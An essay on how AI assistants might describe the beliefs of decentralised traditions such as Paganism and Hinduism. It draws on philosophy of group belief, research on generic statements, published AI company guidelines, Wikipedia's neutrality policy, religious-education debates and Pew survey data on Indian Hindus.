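# How AI assistants should describe the beliefs of traditions with no central authority

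## What it means to say that a tradition believes something

Some religions, philosophies and political movements have leaders who define their teaching, as the pope and bishops do for the Catholic Church. Others, such as Hinduism, Paganism and anarchism, are decentralised traditions, in which no person, body or text has accepted authority to settle belief for all members. Many people now ask AI assistants what these traditions believe. How an assistant should answer depends partly on what it means for a group to believe anything, which is an older problem in philosophy.

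Suppose a user asks, "What do Pagans think about the afterlife?" Contemporary Paganism is a loose family of new religious movements that draw on the pre-Christian religions of Europe and its neighbours. It has many strands (named schools, denominations, lineages or currents within a tradition). Many Wiccans expect to be reborn, some after a rest in a place they call the Summerland. Some Heathens, who honour the old Norse and Germanic gods, speak of joining their ancestors. Other Pagans think that death is the end, or have no opinion. Paganism has no central authority that could declare one of these answers correct or list the permitted ones.

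Elsewhere the same question has more of an official answer, though how much more varies:

- The Catholic Church publishes a catechism, and anyone can look up what it teaches about heaven, purgatory and hell.
- Sunni Islam has no pope, but its four main legal schools recognise one another, so "the Hanafi position" on a point of law means something fairly definite.
- Lutherans have the Augsburg Confession of 1530 and many Presbyterians have the Westminster Confession of the 1640s, and neither document binds the other church.
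- Pagans, taken as a whole, have no catechism, no recognised schools and no common confession.

A user who asks what Catholics believe might want to know what the Catholic Church teaches or what Catholics themselves think. The catechism answers the first question, but the second needs separate evidence because plenty of Catholics disbelieve parts of what the Church teaches. Pagans have no central authority to define official teaching, so a user can only ask what Pagans themselves think, and that question is less simple than it looks.

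### Accounts of group belief

The philosopher David Kocourek starts from a sentence very close to the user's, "Christians believe in the afterlife". On the plainest reading, it means that all Christians, or an overwhelming majority, believe in the afterlife. Philosophers call this the summative account, because it treats a group's belief as a summary of what its members believe. Christian List (2014), in *Three kinds of collective attitudes*, traces the idea to Anthony Quinton, who wrote in 1975 that talk of what a group thinks is only an indirect way of talking about its members. The members need not have met or think of themselves as a group. An outside observer can, for example, work out the majority opinion of everyone born in a given year. The summative account can therefore apply to Pagans, if someone has counted how many of them hold the belief.

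Counting believers involves choices, however, as Pettigrew (2022) shows in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*. One is where to set the threshold. If 62,820,011 Russians in 1916 thought Rasputin evil and 62,820,010 thought him good, it would be a stretch to report that Russia believed he was evil. What the rest of the group thinks also matters. Pettigrew would accept that Russia believed it if 70% thought Rasputin evil and the other 30% had no opinion, but not if the other 30% thought him good. This distinction is important for a religion in which many members have never made up their minds about death. "Most Pagans believe in an afterlife" would describe both a community of 70% believers and 30% undecided and a community of 70% believers and 30% convinced materialists.

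People who give the same answer can also have different reasons for it or mean different things by it. Pettigrew imagines a field in which all the scientists accept one theory. Half accept it because they value simplicity most and think it is simpler, and half because they value explanation most and think it explains more. Each half rejects the other's reasons. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey holds that a group believes something only if its members' grounds would fit together without serious contradiction, so on Lackey's account the field doesn't believe the theory. Pettigrew thinks it does, since the shared conclusion explains which projects the field funds and which textbooks it uses. Both positions have some force, but for someone trying to understand a religion, people's grounds for a belief are often the interesting part. One Pagan may believe in rebirth because of what seem to be memories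 of an earlier life. Another may mean only that nature reuses everything and that no self survives. A survey with a single box for "reincarnation" would count them as agreeing.

In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), Margaret Gilbert rejected the summative account and proposed joint acceptance. On this view, a group believes something when each member has openly expressed willingness to accept it together with the others, and all of them know this. No member has to believe it privately. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a three-person hiring committee presents Caleb as the best candidate. None of the three ranked Caleb first, but Caleb was the only applicant nobody ranked last. It seems right to say that the committee believes Caleb is best.

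Pagans have never all expressed willingness to accept a doctrine of the afterlife, and there is no membership roll from which to call them together. A coven of nine people could do this in an evening, and an association with a membership list and a vote could do it at an annual meeting. Joint acceptance therefore applies to particular bodies within the tradition, not to the tradition as a whole. Even for those bodies, Gilbert's account faces an objection from Lackey, who describes a tobacco company whose executives all know that smoke contains carcinogens but agree, for business reasons, to take the opposite as their common view. Gilbert's account implies that the company believes what its executives agreed on, yet the company would surely be lying if it announced this to the public. Religious bodies also issue statements with courts, journalists and neighbours in mind. Such a statement is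 good evidence of what the body has agreed to put its name to, but weaker evidence of what its members think.

Judgment aggregation, the field that List developed with Philip Pettit, is the study of how a group can form opinions of its own from those of its members. Majority voting can produce contradictory opinions with as few as three people. Suppose one member believes both of two claims, a second believes only the first, and a third believes only the second. Two out of three believe each claim, but two out of three also deny that both are true, so the majority contradicts itself even though every member is consistent. A group that wants a coherent doctrine must therefore sometimes overrule its own majority. List and Pettit proved that the problem is not limited to majority voting. Except in special cases, no rule can guarantee a group consistent and complete opinions on connected questions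 if it settles each question purely by what members think about that question.

Courts, companies and church councils have procedures for deciding which majority should give way when majority opinions conflict, but some communities have no such procedure. List therefore attributes what he calls corporate attitudes, which are beliefs held by a group as an agent in its own right, only to groups organised enough to act as one. An assistant that combines popular Pagan opinions into a consistent theology is deciding for itself which opinions give way, and no Pagan body has authorised it to do so.

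Later accounts seek a middle ground. Mohammad Shokri proposes that a group believes something when a sufficient majority of its members believe it in light of considerations tied to the group, and also believe that most of the others do. This requires no committee, so a decentralised tradition could in principle qualify. But members would need at least a view about what their fellow members think, and they can be badly wrong. List describes cases in which everyone attributes to everyone else an attitude that few of them hold. American students, for example, have thought their classmates were more comfortable with heavy drinking than they were themselves. In 1968, according to a survey that List cites, most white American adults grossly overestimated how many other whites supported racial segregation. Members' reports of "what we believe" are therefore evidence of what they think the group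 believes, and an assistant that learned from such reports could unintentionally repeat their errors.

Of these accounts, only the summative one and its relatives can apply to Pagans at large, and they depend on facts about members that somebody has to collect. A fabricated consensus is a statement that a group holds a view when its members disagree about it or have never been shown to share it. "Pagans believe in reincarnation" might be true of a majority, but it would still be a fabrication if the writer had no evidence of what the majority thinks.

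Pettigrew adds that ascribing a belief to a group can mislead listeners about more than how many members hold it. Take the sentence "The LGBT+ community believes that marriage equality is a priority", and suppose that most LGBT+ people do think so. The word "community" suggests an organised body, so some listeners will suppose that it has rules for forming its opinions and spokespeople to announce them. They will then look for those spokespeople and find people who have appointed themselves to the role. Pettigrew draws here on the political scientist Adolph Reed Jr, who complained in the 1990s about self-appointed leaders of "the Black community". Listeners who wonder how such leaders could know what everyone thinks may conclude that everyone thinks alike, so a true sentence about one topic can lead to false beliefs about others. Pettigrew recommends that speakers stop ascribing beliefs to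 groups wherever misunderstanding is likely and spell out what they mean, though this takes more words. For an assistant, this would mean using attribution, which is saying who holds a view instead of assigning it to the whole group, as in "most respondents in this survey" or "this Druid order teaches".

### Why "Pagans believe" sounds true

Most people say "Pagans believe in reincarnation" rather than "a majority of Pagans believe in reincarnation". Linguists call a sentence that leaves out the quantity in this way a generic statement, or generic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generic Generalizations* points out that "ravens are black" can't answer the question "how many ravens are black?", as "all" or "most" can.

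A generic doesn't specify how many members of a group it describes, so it is hard to refute with a number. *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language* illustrates this with two sentences about boys. A single boy who never plays with trucks disproves "all boys play with trucks" but not "boys play with trucks". Prevalence alone doesn't determine which generics people accept. They accept "ducks lay eggs", though only mature females do, and "ticks carry Lyme disease", though about 1% of ticks carry it. They reject "books are paperbacks" and "humans are right-handed", though these are true of most books and more than nine in ten humans.

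Sarah-Jane Leslie, a philosopher whose work has shaped much of this research, suggested that whether people accept a generic depends partly on its content. People will accept one even when few members of the kind have the property, if the property seems characteristic of the kind, such as how an animal reproduces, or is striking, which usually means dangerous. The nature of the exceptions also matters. A tick without Lyme disease merely lacks the disease, whereas a book that is not a paperback is a hardback, and "books are paperbacks" seems to leave hardbacks out. In *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) ran three preregistered experiments and confirmed that danger makes people more willing to endorse a generic, but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the effect.

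Michael Henry Tessler and Noah Goodman offer a competing explanation based on comparison. In their model, a speaker uses a generic when it would move an uninformed listener's estimate closer to the truth, given how common the property is among similar kinds. "Robins lay eggs" is informative because many kinds of animal lay no eggs, even though only about half of robins do. Religious generics fit this pattern well. "Hindus believe in reincarnation" names a belief that sets Hindus apart from Christians and Muslims. It sounds true to almost everyone, although the Pew Research Center found in a large survey of India that only about four in ten Hindus said they believed in reincarnation.

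A generic that one person accepts when it is true of only a minority can lead another to believe it is true of nearly everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports experiments by Andrei Cimpian and colleagues with invented animals. People were often willing to accept a generic when told that 50%, 30% or even 10% of the animals had the property. Other people, who saw only the generic, gave very high estimates of the percentage, often 100%. Estimates were more realistic for familiar animals, but someone who has never met a Heathen is closer to the position of the participants who read about invented ones, and is also the most likely to ask what Heathens believe.

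Generics may also encourage essentialism, the belief that members of a category share a deep, built-in nature that explains how they look and behave. Marjorie Rhodes, Leslie and Christina Tworek tested this in three studies, reported in *Cultural Transmission of Social Essentialism* (2012). They invented a category of people called Zarpies, who varied in race, ethnicity, age and sex so that nobody could match them to a group they already knew. Four-year-olds and adults saw the same pictures of individual Zarpies, each with some trait or habit. Some participants heard the trait as a generic, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", while others heard that "this Zarpie" was scared of ladybugs. In two studies, children and adults who had heard the generics were more inclined to treat being a Zarpie as a matter of inborn nature. In the third, parents whom the researchers had led to think of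 Zarpies in essentialist terms used more generics when they talked about Zarpies with their children. *What a Loaded Generalization* (2015) takes the results as evidence that people learn from one another to essentialise religions and nationalities, and that generics help to pass the habit on.

Statements like "Pagans believe" don't necessarily make readers think that Paganism is inborn. Noyes and Keil (2020), in *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, taught 240 American children aged four to nine about a new social category, again with generics, but varied whether the traits were biological or cultural. Generics always led the children to think that the traits were not accidental. The four- and five-year-olds attributed the traits to upbringing, while the older children chose between nature and upbringing according to the type of trait. A belief about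 the afterlife is clearly cultural, so a generic about it is more likely to have a milder effect, giving readers the impression that the belief comes with membership and that a Pagan without it is an exception.

The philosopher Katherine Ritchie defends some generics, such as "women are expected to want children", because they describe a structural condition that a percentage would not show. Her defence covers sentences about how a society treats a group. It gives much less support to sentences about what the group's members privately think, because there the reader wants the percentage, or at least the range.

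### Who counts as a member

Some generics, such as "Friends don't let friends drive drunk", are demands rather than descriptions of what people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects such sentences with words that have both a descriptive and an evaluative sense. A professional researcher who cares only about grants is a scientist in the descriptive sense but, many would say, not in the evaluative one. "Anarchist" also has both senses. "Anarchists oppose capitalism" can be a report of what self-described anarchists think, or it can set a condition for deserving the name. Someone who favours both free markets and the abolition of the state will hear the second meaning.

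A boundary dispute is a disagreement inside a tradition over who counts as a member. It affects any headcount because it changes who is counted. If 1,000 people use a tradition's name and 600 of them accept some claim, the claim has a majority. If a rival faction then refuses to recognise 300 of those 600, only 300 of the remaining 700 accept the claim, about 43%, so it becomes a minority view even though nobody has changed their mind.

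Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, explained why disputes of this type may never end. If two people disagree about whether a picture is in oils or in tempera, they can settle it by inspecting the paint, because they agree on what the words mean. But they may agree about every brushstroke and still disagree about whether the picture is a work of art. Gallie called concepts such as art, democracy and social justice essentially contested, meaning that their proper use involves endless argument about what their proper use is. Each names something that people value and that has several parts, which rival users rank differently. Users also know that others contest their ranking, and they claim descent from a common exemplar, as Christian denominations do from the early church. Gallie thought the rivalry could be healthy, since each side has to keep improving its case.

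If "anarchist" is an essentially contested concept in Gallie's sense, a definition cannot simply settle who counts as one, because any definition worth arguing about will favor one side. Gallie's account gives a neutral describer a reason to report the dispute over membership as part of the tradition. It does not imply that all sides are equally good, and it fits some labels better than others. Someone has to show that the rivals share an exemplar, since a newcomer may be using the same word for something else.

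Another approach is to stop looking for a belief that every member shares. Ludwig Wittgenstein, in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), observed that board games, card games and ball games have no single feature in common but resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. Biologists and anthropologists later made the idea stricter and called it polythetic definition. A class is polythetic if each member has many of the features on a list, many members have each feature, and no feature is necessary for membership. For example, if five people each lack a different one of five features, each person has four of the features, but no feature is common to all five people.

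A polythetic definition can describe what makes Paganism recognisable, perhaps seasonal festivals, several gods, reverence for nature, magic and ancestors, without excluding Pagans who do not believe in gods. But almost anything resembles almost anything else in some respect, and the definition does not explain why it lists these features and not others, or how many are enough. The tradition's members may well contest the writer's choice of features.

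### A portrait that fits nobody

Suppose that a tradition's membership has been settled and a good survey finds that 60% of members hold each of five beliefs (the figures are invented): belief in many gods, in rebirth, in magic, in the presence of ancestors and in the divinity of nature. An assistant could accurately report each one as a majority view. It could not conclude that the typical member holds all five, because the separate percentages don't show how many members do.

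If the beliefs are independent, so that holding one makes a person neither more nor less likely to hold another, the share who hold all five is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078,

or about 8%. Roughly 35% would hold exactly three of the five, which makes three the commonest number. More than nine members in ten would differ from the "typical" one on at least one point.

Beliefs are seldom independent, and the survey's five percentages don't show how they overlap. If the same 60% of members hold all five beliefs and the other 40% hold none, 60% match the portrait. The share can't be higher, because only 60% hold any one of the beliefs. It could also be zero. There are ten ways to choose three beliefs out of five. If a different tenth of the members holds each combination and no other beliefs from the list, nobody holds more than three. Each belief appears in six of the ten combinations,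 so 60% of members still hold it, as the survey found.

A list of majority beliefs may not describe any actual member. If 60% of members hold each of five beliefs, 40% lack each one, and those shares add up to 200% of the membership, which is enough for everyone to lack at least one belief. To guarantee that at least one member holds all five, the shares must add up to less than 100%, so more than 80% of members must hold each belief. If 90% hold each, at least half hold all five. A longer list requires larger majorities. Pettigrew describes 100 safety testers who watch 100 tests on a batch of pencil sharpeners, where each tester doubts the result of a different test. Ninety-nine per cent of them accept any given result, but none believes that the batch passed every test. Pettigrew thinks it correct to say that the group believes the batch is safe, because what mainly matters in that case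 is how widely the testers accept each result. But a user who asks what a typical Pagan believes wants to know how the beliefs go together in one person, and a description that fits nobody is a poor answer to that question.

In real traditions, beliefs tend to cluster by strand because people learn them together from the same teachers and books. This moves the overlap towards the upper end of the range. If 60% hold all five beliefs and 40% hold none, the problem with the portrait is that it accurately describes one strand but leaves out the others. The five percentages are the same in all these cases, so telling the cases apart requires knowing which beliefs occur together in the same people.

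## Written rules for describing traditions, from AI companies, schools and Wikipedia

AI companies publish documents on how they want their models to behave, and two of the best known include instructions relevant to describing religions and political movements. Schoolteachers and encyclopedia editors have had similar rules for much longer. The rules differ on which views to include, how much space to give each, and whether the people described should recognise themselves in the account.

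### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its rules for AI behaviour the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), the section "Assume an objective point of view" has different rules for different types of question. On factual questions, the assistant should rely on evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, though it should plainly condemn slavery and genocide.

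The question "What do Pagans think about the afterlife?" doesn't fit neatly into either type. It is a factual question, but it is about people's opinions on a matter that science doesn't settle. Two other instructions in the section apply more directly. When the assistant presents "less mainstream cultural, religious, or political traditions or institutions", it should supply proper cultural context and represent the group with respect. When a topic has several perspectives, it should describe the significant ones fairly, give the strongest arguments for each, and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". The second instruction is a version of due weight, the principle of giving each view space in proportion to its standing in the sources or among members.

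OpenAI illustrates the demand for respect with a user who asks what a jirga is and whether people in Afghanistan still use them. OpenAI approves an answer that describes a jirga as a traditional council of elders, found in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, that resolves disputes under Pashtunwali, the customary law of the Pashtuns. According to the answer, people value jirgas for decisions they trust, especially where formal courts are hard to reach, but some rulings have drawn criticism for conflicting with national law or human rights standards. OpenAI rejects a two-sentence answer that calls the jirga a tribal council and suggests that modern courts should replace it, because it considers that answer judgmental and lacking in cultural respect.

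The approved answer is clearly better, but mostly in its tone and context. It hardly ever says who holds which view, so a reader can't tell who values jirgas and who criticises them. The criticism seems to come from governments and international bodies, and the answer leaves out critics who live under jirgas themselves. In 2013, for example, Tabassum Adnan founded a women's jirga in Pakistan's Swat valley, where the men's councils shut women out.

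Other parts of the Spec count against a blanket disclaimer, an answer that says views vary but reports none of them. OpenAI lists selective omission of viewpoints among the ways an assistant might steer a user, and treats refusal to discuss a polarising topic as an agenda in itself. It also marks "this is a complex question with many differing perspectives" as a violation when the user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, but that example doesn't forbid the same opening where perspectives really do differ. The rule on honesty counts deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as lying by omission. An assistant comes close to that if it knows what Wiccans and Heathens tend to think about death but says only that Pagans differ, or if it knows they differ but reports a consensus.

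Explicit instructions override the default of objectivity. A user can ask for the view of one school of Hindu philosophy, and a developer can build an app that always answers from one lineage's standpoint. OpenAI gives the political example of a developer who tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. It notes that the app's user may not know about the instruction. The religious equivalent would be an app that gives one guru's teaching in sentences beginning "Hindus believe". In ChatGPT itself, the assistant must not let outside customisation make it leave out information in ways that would undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

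These principles seem to have public support. OpenAI found that participants' rankings of possible answers agreed, on average, about 80% of the time with rankings a model made by applying the Spec. Agreement was high on objectivity, and disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual content and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. This is weak evidence about decentralised traditions, because a member of the public can prefer the more balanced-looking of two answers about Heathens without knowing whether Heathens would accept either.

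### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 revision added principles for users under 18 and otherwise made only minor edits. The August 2026 revision clarified, among other things, how an assistant should handle false or unsupported premises. The notes don't connect this with religion, but it is relevant to questions like "What do Pagans believe happens after death?" That question assumes that Pagans share a belief about it, and an assistant that answers with a single belief has accepted the premise without checking it.

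The largest revision, on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the reason is that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also dropped most of the rules on style and now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant".

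Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes objectivity as one of the stronger defaults that OpenAI retained in its Model Spec. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. A new subsection covers the use of context such as earlier conversations and stored memories. If a user has mentioned belonging to a Druid order and later asks what Pagans think about death, a sensible way to apply both rules is to begin with Druids because of that context, without presenting their views as those of Pagans in general.

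The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. He objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The older jirga example has the same weakness, because almost anyone would reject the rude answer. A harder example would compare three polite answers, one that reports a consensus, one that reports a split, and one that reports the split in the wrong proportions.

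### Where respect and proportion conflict

An assistant can usually give both cultural context and proportionate attention when it describes a large tradition with a few big strands, but doing both is harder for a small tradition or a minority strand.

Suppose a tradition has five strands, with 50%, 25%, 15%, 7% and 3% of its members (the figures are invented), and an assistant has 300 words to describe what they think about death. If it divides the words in proportion to membership, the strands get 150, 75, 45, 21 and 9 words. Nine words are enough to name the smallest strand and perhaps state its conclusion, but not to add the cultural context that the Model Spec also requires, and a conclusion without its context often sounds foolish. If the assistant instead gives each strand at least the 40 words it might need to be described fairly, the smallest gets over 13% of the answer, more than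 four times its share of the members, and a reader could easily overestimate how common it is.

The instruction on proportion also leaves open whose acceptance counts. In almost any country, hardly anyone accepts that Odin exists, so an assistant that weighed views by their acceptance in the general population would devote most of an answer about Heathen belief to the views of people who aren't Heathens. Acceptance among members makes more sense for a question about a tradition, but the figures often don't exist, and a dispute over who counts as a member can change them.

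"Evidential support" is also ambiguous, since it could mean evidence that a view is true or evidence that people hold it. On the first reading, an account of Pagan views of the afterlife should perhaps favour the Pagans who think death is the end, since they can appeal to biology, but that would badly misdescribe what Pagans believe. The first reading suits other questions better, especially historical ones. Some Wiccans have held that their religion survived in secret from pre-Christian times, but historians have found no good evidence that it did. An assistant asked how old Wicca is should report what historians have found, however many Wiccans disagree. If the user asks what Wiccans believe about their origins, it should give both accounts and say who holds each.

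An assistant can partly reconcile the two demands by giving every strand it mentions enough words to state its view accurately, and conveying proportion by saying how common each strand is, with a short phrase such as "a small minority". This works for a tradition with five strands, but fifty are too many to describe this way, so the assistant still has to decide which to mention.

Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, argues in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) that objectivity is too incoherent a concept to be useful. For controversial political topics, he would replace it with "maximum equal approval". As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on every side. This makes insider recognition (whether members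 of a strand accept the description of their own view as accurate) part of the definition of neutrality. It also protects small strands, because a strand with 3% of a tradition's members would count as a side just as one with 50% would. But somebody must first decide what the sides are. In a dispute over whether free-market anarchists are anarchists, one side will approve only of an answer that leaves them out, and including them in the survey already takes a position.

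### Claude's constitution

Anthropic published a new constitution for its assistant Claude in January 2026. It mostly explains the values Anthropic hopes Claude will have and leaves Claude to apply them. Mowshowitz contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action, and thinks the October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec widened the gap.

A passage on even-handedness compares Claude with a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on both sides of deep moral and political divisions. By default, Claude should offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on the most heated ones. It should be able to make the strongest case for a position it doesn't hold, in terms that people who hold it would recognise and endorse. It should still avoid false balance where the evidence is clear.

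The demand for recognition is stronger than OpenAI's demand for respect, because a respectful description can still be wrong in ways that only a member of the strand would notice. A Heathen might find nothing disrespectful in the statement that Heathens hope to go to Valhalla, but still object that many Heathens don't expect to go there.

In a passage on pluralism, Anthropic notes that Claude's behaviour affects people across many traditions, religions and worldviews. It asks Claude to act, where feasible, in ways that a very wide variety of people could reasonably accept, to help people on their own terms, and to be wary of "homogenizing or flattening the world's diversity". In its discussion of honesty, Anthropic says that explaining what a religious teaching means to those who believe it doesn't count as endorsing it, so Claude need not keep interrupting the explanation with disclaimers.

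In research on how models portray groups, flattening means describing a group as more uniform than it is. Anthropic's warning about flattening also covers people becoming more alike because they all consult the same assistant. Flattened descriptions could contribute to this. Members can misjudge what the rest of their group thinks, so a new Pagan who asks an assistant what Pagans believe may treat the reply as a standard to live up to. If millions of people receive the same tidy summary, the tradition may gradually come to resemble it.

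Other companies' published rules add little on this subject. Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. In July 2025, xAI published instructions for its chatbot Grok to look for diverse sources representing all parties when a question involved subjective claims. This is useful research advice, but it doesn't help identify the parties within a religion.

OpenAI's October 2025 Spec names religious traditions in its instruction on respect, and Anthropic's constitution refers to religion in its passages on pluralism and honesty. David Wingate, a computer scientist who has worked on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) for how models handle religion, remarked in 2026 that neither document mentions religion, which is not literally true. His complaint that neither company gives a worked-out policy is much more accurate. Both documents mainly cover disputes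 between sides, such as supporters and opponents of higher taxes, and whether the model should join in. They give much less guidance on describing a side that is itself divided, and none on which strands an answer should name, what evidence justifies the word "most", or what to do when believers and historians disagree.

### Wikipedia's rules on weight and attribution

Wikipedia's volunteer editors do have a detailed policy on most of these points, because they have had to settle arguments over thousands of articles on religion. Their neutrality policy requires articles to represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion to each view's prominence in those sources. OpenAI's commentary on its own rule has a very similar phrase, "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources".

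Wikipedia's editors, however, judge a view's prominence by its coverage in reliable sources and explicitly exclude how common it is among the general public. This choice affects how an article describes Hinduism. Reference works treat rebirth as a central Hindu teaching, so an article should give it plenty of space. But only a minority of Hindus in Pew's survey of India said they believed in it, so a description based on members' beliefs would present it as a minority belief. Either description is accurate if the writer makes clear whether it covers the teaching in the literature or the opinions of living Hindus.

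The policy's rule of thumb for minority views comes from Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder. An editor should easily be able to support a majority view from standard reference texts, and to name prominent adherents of a view held by a significant minority. A view held by only a tiny minority generally belongs in an article of its own, if anywhere. A strand can therefore get one line in the general article and several thousand words elsewhere, which eases the conflict between respect and proportion. An assistant has no separate article for the detail, but it can name the strand and offer to say more.

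The policy also gives a model for writing about religious disagreement, using an invented faith called Frisbeetarianism. The editor should write that certain Frisbeetarians, such as a named clergyman, hold particular doctrines and consider them original to the faith, rather than attribute those doctrines to all Frisbeetarians. The editor then adds that other sects, influenced by named historians and archaeologists, have kept one of those doctrines and given up another. This attributes every claim to the people who hold it and tells the reader both what believers think and why some of them changed their minds.

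Two Wikipedia rules guard against fabricated consensus. An editor who writes that most scholars hold a view needs a source that directly says so, and citing many scholars who agree isn't enough. Editors also may not combine several sources to reach a conclusion that none of them states. An assistant that followed the second rule could not combine five separate majority beliefs into a typical Pagan. Wikipedia's style guide also discourages phrases such as "some people say", which look like attribution but don't identify anyone.

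The policy's main weakness is its reliance on published sources. Strands that write books and attract scholars will look bigger than strands that pass on their practice by word of mouth. A village goddess with many thousands of worshippers may have less written about her than a philosophical school with a few hundred living adherents. Editors defend the rule because they can check a published source but usually can't check a stranger's claim about what villagers believe. Language models learn largely from written text, so they probably share the bias toward well-documented strands, whether or not anyone gives them the rule.

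### Teaching about religion in schools

US public schools may teach about religion but may not promote it. In 2010, the American Academy of Religion, the main association of scholars in the field, published guidelines for these schools. The guidelines assume that religions are internally diverse, change over time, and are embedded in culture. They also distinguish an academic approach, which describes what people believe, from a devotional one, which encourages pupils to believe it.

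Each premise rules out a different mistake. Teaching a single Buddhist view of war overlooks internal diversity, and describing modern Hindus entirely from ancient texts overlooks change. Treating Paganism as a list of doctrines overlooks culture, since a Heathen in Iceland and a Heathen in Texas may share the same myths but live very differently. An assistant could use all three premises as a checklist by naming the strands within a tradition, dating its evidence and saying which country the evidence comes from. But the premises don't help a teacher decide which strands to cover, or how many.

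England has moved further from the textbook list of religions. Religious education is compulsory in its state-funded schools, though parents can withdraw their children, and most local authorities have traditionally taught it as a survey of six major faiths. In 2018 the Commission on Religious Education, an independent body set up by the subject's national council, proposed renaming it "Religion and Worldviews". The commission defined a worldview as a person's way of understanding, experiencing and responding to the world. It distinguished institutional worldviews, which organised groups share, from personal ones, which may draw on several institutions or none. Pupils would study how the two interact, including how a particular Hindu or humanist differs from the textbook description.

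The Board of Deputies of British Jews feared that the proposal would dilute the subject, and the Catholic Education Service thought it would change the subject's basic character. Damian Hinds, then education secretary, declined to take up the plan that December, citing teachers' workload and the risk of dilution. These objections reflect a serious worry that children who hear that every religion is diverse, that it keeps changing and that each believer is different may finish the course having learned that blanket disclaimer but unable to say anything definite about any religion.

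In the 1990s Robert Jackson of the University of Warwick, who had studied Hindu children in Coventry with Eleanor Nesbitt, proposed that pupils look at religion on three levels: individuals, the groups they belong to, and the wider tradition. Andrew Wright objected that this reduced religions to collections of individuals and left pupils with no tradition whose claims they could examine. Jackson replied that the tradition remains, as a changing whole that pupils understand by moving back and forth between it and particular people.

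Supporters of the worldviews approach can similarly reply that lessons on diversity are empty only if the teacher gives no specifics. A class learns something definite when it studies how one Vaishnava family worships Krishna, how a follower of Advaita Vedanta understands the self, and what the two would disagree about. The school inspectorate Ofsted reported in 2024 that religious education in England often lacked substance. That finding covered the subject as a whole, so it doesn't show that the worldviews approach caused the problem, but it does suggest that teachers find depth hard to achieve under any approach.

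The reply is strongest when there is time to study a few cases properly. A class with one lesson a week must leave out most strands, and pupils may assume the Vaishnava family is typical of Hindus unless the teacher explains how it was chosen. An assistant has even less space in a single answer, but the user can ask a follow-up question straight away.

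## Hinduism as surveys, courts and scholars describe it

Hinduism has about 1.2 billion followers, roughly 95% of whom live in India. Surveys, Indian courts, scholars and Hindu organisations describe it differently, even on such basic points as whether Hindus believe in rebirth and whether Hinduism is a single religion.

### What Hindus in India told interviewers

The best survey evidence comes from the Pew Research Center's *Religion in India* (2021). Interviewers spoke face to face with 29,999 adults, including 22,975 Hindus, in 17 languages between 17 November 2019 and 23 March 2020. They could not survey the Kashmir Valley because of security problems, or Manipur and Sikkim because the COVID-19 pandemic had started, but about 98% of Indian adults could have been selected. The response rate was 86%.

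The Pew Research Center's *Beliefs about God* reports that, when offered three descriptions of God, 61% of Hindus chose "only one God with many manifestations" and 7% chose "many gods". The answers varied by region. In the South, 18% chose many gods, and in the Northeast, 56% chose one God alone. Few Hindus describe their own belief as polytheistic, although Western writers have often described Hinduism that way.

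Interviewers showed Hindus who believe in God a card with pictures of 15 deities and asked which god they felt closest to. Shiva was the most common choice, at 44%, but 84% chose more than one god or said they had many personal gods. So did 82% of the Hindus who had said there is only one God. Whether people in this last group are polytheists depends on whether the word describes what people believe about God or whom they pray to. An assistant can report both findings without using the label.

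The Pew Research Center's *Religious beliefs* (2021) gives the shares of Indian Hindus who hold various other beliefs:

| Belief | Share of Hindus in India |
|---|---|
| The Ganges has the power to purify | 81% |
| Karma | 77% |
| Fate | 73% |
| Heaven | 56% |
| Moksha (release from the cycle of rebirth) | 47% |
| Reincarnation | 40% |

Karma is the idea that people benefit from their good deeds and suffer for their bad ones, often in their next life. A large majority of Hindus believe in it, but the same share of Indian Muslims do too, so it doesn't set Hindus apart from their neighbours. The generalisation is also riskier in southern India, where only about half of people believe in karma, compared with at least 72% in every other region. The same pattern holds among Hindus.

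Belief in reincarnation was only slightly more common among Hindus who called religion very important in their lives (41%) than among other Hindus (37%), so weak faith doesn't explain the low overall figure. More puzzling, the figure for moksha means that at least 7% of Hindus believe in release from the cycle of rebirth but did not say they believe in rebirth. Some may understand moksha simply as peace or union with God after death. Others may believe in another life but not recognise the interviewer's word for it.

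A later survey found a higher share. Evans, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs about the afterlife*, reported that about half of Indian Hindus believed in reincarnation in 2024, when the questionnaire defined it as people being "reborn in this world again and again". The two results don't show whether the increase came from the wording, the sample or a real change of opinion. An assistant can fairly say that surveys put the share between 40% and about half, but it doesn't have good evidence for saying "most".

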